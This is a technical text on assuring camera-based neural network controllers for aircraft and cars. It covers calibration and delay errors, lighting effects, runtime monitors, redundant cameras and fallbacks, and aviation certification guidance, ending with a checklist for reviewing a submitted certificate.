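A calibration error is easy to miss because the run looks smooth. The taxiing aircraft steers by −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂, where p̂ is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ̂ is the estimated heading in degrees. If the camera has turned by one degree on its mount, θ̂ is off by one degree. The aircraft then rolls straight only where 0.74·p cancels the resulting error of 0.44, which is 0.59 metres from the centreline. If the camera has turned by 2.5 degrees, the offset is about 1.5 metres, the most that Boeing allowed for TaxiNet.

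Delay can make a loop unstable even if every estimate is exact. The earlier one-dimensional machine, x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − 0.6·x(t), halves its distance from the target at each step. If the controller acts on an image that is one step old, the last term becomes 0.6·x(t−1). The state then oscillates, and the swings shrink by only 23 per cent per step. With images two steps old, the swings grow by 0.4 per cent per step. A test that compares each estimate with the true state when the image was taken would find no error, so the delay has to be measured separately.

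The pendulum's policy infers speed from two images taken 0.02 seconds apart. If the camera drops a frame, the images are 0.04 seconds apart and the rod seems to move twice as fast as it does. If the software fills the gap by repeating the last image, the rod seems to stand still.

The effect of light can be very large. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. They used simulator images from the taxiing research, and report a squared error that combines distance and heading:

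| Network trained on | Error in the afternoon | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon images | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning images | 4.7 | 103.4 |
| Night images | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four light conditions | 3.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions did better at night than the one trained only on night images, but its error at night was still about four times its error in the afternoon. An error bound measured during the day therefore can't be relied on at night.

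A partly blocked view can cause failures near the edge of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal compared the starting states that lead to failure when the taxiing controller uses the network's estimates with those that lead to failure when the estimates are perfect. The additional failures with the network were mostly near the edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera sees only a small part of the runway, and the network's estimates are poor. Test runs that start near the centreline would not have revealed these failures.

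### Comparing the controller's response to real and modelled images

If the proof uses a surrogate camera or a scene model, the most useful quantity to measure is the difference it makes to the action:

1. Choose states from the whole certified region, including its edge, and move the machine to each one. Measure the true state with an independent instrument, such as a motion-capture system or a surveyed track.
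2. Take a picture with the real camera and record the policy's action.
3. Generate the modelled images for the same state under all permitted conditions, and find the action closest to the real one. The difference is the gap for that state.
4. Widen the verifier's range of actions by an amount no smaller than the largest gap, and repeat the proof.

If the model gives bounds on the images instead of single images, the third step is to check whether the real action lies within the resulting range of actions.

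The choice of test states matters because a surrogate is usually most accurate near the states in its training images. Akinwande and colleagues collected their training images from runs in which the controller received the true state. A car driven this way avoids some situations that a car with perception errors gets into, so a fair test has to include those situations.

The instrument that supplies the true state also needs checking. At 30 metres per second, a timing error of 20 milliseconds between the camera and the instrument puts the car's measured position off by 0.6 metres, more than three times the 0.17-metre average error of the best distance network in the braking study.

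Altering recorded images is an easier way to look for weaknesses. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) vary the brightness of driving images, rotate and shift them, and add motion blur. Rotation and shift roughly imitate a camera that has moved on its mount. They train an image generator on the altered images, join it to the driving network, and use a verifier to check statements such as "images of left turns lead to left steering". Because these checks cover one image at a time and involve no equations of motion, they can show that a small knock to the camera reverses the steering, but not that the car stays in its lane.

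### Counting how often the error exceeds its bound

For a loop with a separate perception network, the corresponding test is to record the error e on the real machine and count how often |e| exceeds the bound γ. If the proof assumes |e| ≤ γ at all times, a single larger error shows that the assumption is false.

Suppose that a ten-minute drive at 30 frames per second contains no exceedance. With 18,000 independent samples, the formula for clean runs would give 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.017 per cent of frames exceed the bound. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the correlation between the errors in neighbouring frames is ρ and falls by the same factor with every further frame, N frames determine the average error about as well as

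N·(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, the factor is about 0.01. The 30 frames of one second are then worth 0.3 independent samples, and the whole drive is worth about 180. With 180 samples, the bound is 1.7 per cent, about a hundred times weaker.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula accounts only for correlations that fade within seconds. The weather, the road and the camera's mounting stay the same for the whole drive, so for those conditions the drive counts as one sample. It is safest to count runs instead of frames, and to spread the runs over different days and places.

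The count should also record how large each exceedance is and how long it lasts. Exceeding the bound in 0.1 per cent of frames could mean one isolated frame every 33 seconds or a two-second failure every 33 minutes. The one-dimensional machine recovers from a single estimate that is off by 3, but a second such estimate in a row moves it to about 2.7, and its error bound holds only up to 2.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

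Testing before deployment can't cover every image, so engineers add monitors that look for trouble while the machine runs. A monitor can't compute e, because the true state is unknown. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the available substitutes into three kinds, with runway detection during landing as their example:

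- Operating-condition monitors check whether quantities such as light, weather and position are within the range the system was designed for. They miss failures that happen inside this range.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors compare each image with the training data. One method compresses the image, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Such monitors may reject a strange image that the network handles well, or accept an ordinary one that it gets wrong.
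- Model-failure monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal signals or outputs, such as a runway that disappears between two frames.

The first kind of monitor fits a certificate best, because a proof holds for a stated range of conditions and the monitor can directly check whether conditions fall within it. We can estimate how well it might work from the simulated landings of Li, Yang and colleagues, who used perception contracts to sort conditions into accepted and excluded. A monitor that refused the excluded conditions would have prevented all 8 failed landings and stopped 2 of the 32 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. For the drone, it would have prevented all 19 failures and stopped 1 of 21 successful flights. These figures assume the monitor measures the light exactly, and they depend on how many flights the researchers chose to simulate under each kind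 of condition.

### Checking the estimate against known geometry

A monitor can test the estimate itself if the image contains more information than the estimate needs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. Their network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners, and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. The check has three steps:

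1. Find the camera pose that best explains the points.
2. Calculate where the points should appear from that pose.
3. Divide the remaining differences by the predicted standard deviations, square them and add them up. Reject the image if the sum is too large.

They don't rely on the predicted standard deviations alone, because a network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

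Four corners have eight image coordinates, and a pose has six. If the errors are normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds c is e^(−c/2). (The algorithm as printed rejects an image when the probability density is high, which would reject the best fits. It should use the cumulative probability.) This gives us the trade-off between false alarms and detection:

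| Threshold c | False alarms at 30 frames per second | Error detected about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1.5 per second | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 23.2 | 1 per hour | 4.8 standard deviations |

The right-hand column shows only the part of the error that no change of pose could explain. This part lies in two of the eight dimensions, and the check can't detect errors in the other six. If the network shifts all four corners exactly as a sideways movement of the aircraft would, the points fit a wrong pose perfectly. A camera that has turned on its mount also passes, since its images look the same as if the aircraft had turned. The check is good at finding a single misplaced corner, but it can't replace calibration or a second source of position.

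### Disagreeing cameras and the fallback

Paul and colleagues add a second source by using three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each has its own network and a filter that rejects unusual images. The flight management system must announce a failure when the three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The three-camera design catches a fault in one camera, but it may not catch a fault that all three share. If the three networks were trained on the same daytime images, they may all give the same wrong position at night. The public training images also come only from a camera on the right wing, so they don't support claims about the other two. Paul and colleagues present this design as a simple illustration and list reliable detection of network failures during operation among the open questions.

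Waiting ten cycles avoids many false alarms, but the machine keeps moving in the meantime. Suppose the one-dimensional machine has a backup controller with a separate sensor, certified for |x| ≤ 2. If the main estimate stays off by 3, the backup can still take over after one step but not after two, and by the tenth step the machine is at 3.6. A certificate for the combined system therefore has to show that, even after the longest possible detection delay, the state is still inside the backup's region of attraction when the monitor hands over control.

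A car can fall back on braking, and an aircraft on approach can climb away and try again, but an aircraft that has just touched down needs steering immediately. Paul and colleagues classify both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. A false alarm that turns off all three networks causes loss of steering. For a function like this, the limit on the rate of false alarms is as much a safety requirement as the limit on the rate of missed failures.

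### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for learned components. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as its response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

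In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aviation industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the European authority, EASA, as writing general guidance first, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as learning from individual applications. One early FAA case was a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. A wrong answer has minor consequences because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

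Both authorities are cautious about more critical uses. In aviation, software and hardware have an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first. A camera-based controller that steers an aircraft after touchdown would be at level A. The first version of a joint industry standard, ED-324, covers only C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

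The evidence that the authorities ask for mainly concerns the network and its data. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA's guidance includes:

- test results on independent data that represent the operating conditions
- a quantified limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data
- evidence that small changes and unusual conditions do not cause failures
- records of how the developers collected, labelled and checked the data.

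The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to input changes and data coverage, and then show that the deployed system meets them. EASA (2026) also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment.

None of these accounts lists a region-of-attraction proof as a requirement, reports that an authority has accepted one, or rules one out. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that formal methods for neural networks are "being explored" as a means of compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools or methods to use for EASA's objectives.

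The report by Paul and colleagues is the closest to the subject, because its network controls the steering. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. It requires three arguments: that the specified behaviour is what the users need, that the system implements it under foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. The report does not prescribe how to support these arguments. A region-of-attraction proof could support the second, since it relates the size of the perception error to where the aircraft goes. An applicant would have to persuade the authority, case by case, that the proof supports the argument, and would still need the tests on real images.

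For cars, the best-known counterpart is UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that was also considered when ED-324 was written. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and likewise leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer.

### A checklist for a submitted certificate

| Subject | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which machine, camera, lens and network version does the certificate cover? | Version records, and a rule for which changes require a new proof |
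| System | Does the proof cover the deployed policy or a simpler replacement? | The network file that the verifier used, compared with the one on the machine |
| Claim | Does the state converge to a point or a set, reach a goal by a deadline, or succeed with some probability? | The exact statement, with the starting set and final set in metres and degrees |
| Claim | Will the machine always start inside the certified set? | Logs of real starting states, including those after a handover |
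| Assumption | What replaces the camera map: an error bound, a generator or a scene model? | The largest gap or error on real images across the whole set, and confirmation that the proof allows for it |
| Assumption | What are the limits on light, moving objects and blocked views? | Independent runs at and near each limit, with the number of runs fixed in advance |
| Assumption | What are the limits on calibration, delay and frame rate? | Measurements on the real machine, repeated after maintenance |
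| Assumption | Are the equations of motion accurate? | Recorded movements compared with predictions, and a disturbance term in the proof that covers the difference |
| Monitor | Which breaches can it detect, and how quickly? | Missed failures and false alarms per hour, with a list of errors it can't detect |
| Fallback | Can the backup recover from every state at which it may take over? | A region of attraction for the backup that contains all of these states |
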